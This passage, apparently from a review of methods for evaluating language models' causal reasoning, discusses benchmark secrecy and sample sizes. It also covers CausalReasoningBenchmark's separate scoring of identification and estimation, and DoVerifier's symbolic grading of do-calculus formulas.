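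The same researchers suggest keeping secret both the program that generates the questions and everything it produces, as some evaluations of causal inference methods have already done. This prevents a model from learning patterns in the program's questions during training. The questions may still resemble some in the training data, because two people who write questions about confounders may well write similar ones. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

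Such an experiment needs many questions. If accuracy is around 70% and each of the four combinations needed for one interaction has 1,000 different questions, the margin of error on the interaction is nearly six points either way. Giving the model the same questions under each prompt usually reduces the margin, because some questions are hard whatever the prompt. But many prompt effects in this field are smaller than six points, so a study with a few hundred questions is too small to reliably detect whether they change with the material.

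### Separate scores for the method and the calculation

In the patient example, a model has to decide to hold severity fixed and then calculate that the treatment adds ten percentage points. It could choose the right method but make an arithmetic error, or correctly calculate the raw comparison, which ignores severity. Researchers call choosing the method "identification" and doing the calculation "estimation". A score based only on the final answer can't show which of the two a prompt improved.

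*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores how a model sets up a causal analysis separately from its estimate of the effect. The 174 questions and 139 datasets come from published political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, the model has to name the research design, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to hold fixed and any details specific to the design, and then estimate the effect. The researchers check each of these choices against a reference solution.

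With reasoning turned on and a Python environment for the calculations, GPT-5.3 named the right general design for 81.0% of the questions, but its full specification was correct for only 37.9%. Its estimates were much better than that suggests, with a typical error of 13.5% and 83.3% of them within the reference solution's 95% confidence interval. Judging the model by its estimates alone would badly overstate how often it specified the analysis correctly.

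The gap was widest for studies that require adjusting for measured confounders. GPT-5.3 named the right design for only 40% of these questions, yet its typical error was 4%, the lowest for any design with more than one question. In 24 cases, all based on one dataset about home visits to infants, it treated an observational study as a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing. Its estimates could still be close to the reference because ignoring a confounder does little harm when the confounding is weak. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the questions misled the model. It may instead have made the mistake because it recognised the data from prior exposure. The original study of these infants was a randomised trial, and researchers later adapted its data to test methods for observational studies.

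The 37.9% figure probably understates how many of GPT-5.3's specifications were correct. Forty-four of the questions used regression discontinuity, a design that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election. In 28 of them, GPT-5.3 called the result a "local average treatment effect", while the answer key has "conditional average treatment effect". Many researchers use the model's term for this design, and accepting it could raise the share of fully correct specifications to as much as 54%. The most common mistake, leaving out variables that the analysis needs to hold fixed, is harder to excuse and occurred in 42 of the 108 incorrect specifications.

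The study provides a way to score prompts, but it used only one, so it cannot show how the effects of different prompts compare. The next step would be to run the same questions with and without help choosing the design.

### Grading formulas by what they mean

Scoring the method is also difficult because two formulas can look different and mean the same thing. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, P(recovery | do(treatment)) equals P(recovery | treatment), but a grader that looks for an exact match will reject one of them. The grader should treat the two as different when doctors give the treatment to sicker patients, because they are then no longer equal.

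He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a program called DoVerifier to make this distinction. It takes two formulas and a causal graph, then applies the rules of do-calculus and probability one at a time to try to transform one formula into the other. The do-calculus rules specify when the graph permits dropping an observation or intervention, or replacing an intervention with an observation. If the program finds a derivation within 20 steps, it accepts the model's formula.

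The researchers used the method to grade four small models' answers on CLadder, and compared it with exact matching and GPT-4o grading. Each score is the share of answers that a method accepted.

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as grader | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

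Mistral 7B scores 22 points below Gemma 7B with exact matching but ten points above it with DoVerifier. GPT-4o was an unreliable grader. It accepted only 66% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers, although 88% matched the reference exactly, so it must have rejected correct answers in at least 22% of all cases.

Exact matching can distort comparisons between prompts because a solved example also shows the model how to write its formula. A model that had only copied the notation would seem to have become better at causal inference. DoVerifier should largely remove that effect.

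The program can also accept answers that don't show causal reasoning. Most of the answers it changed from wrong to correct were formulas that still contained "do" where the reference used ordinary probabilities. The two forms are equivalent on the given graph, but a model needs backdoor adjustment to get from the first to the second. A model could therefore get credit for restating the question in symbols. Requiring a final formula without "do" would fix this. The program also relies on a causal graph that may come from the model itself, so a separate check has to confirm that the graph matches the question.

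He and colleagues also used the program to give the models feedback, such as a warning that they had held fixed a variable on the path from cause to effect. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 73% to 93% after one round. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from asking again. A control that asked the model to try again without causal feedback would show how much.
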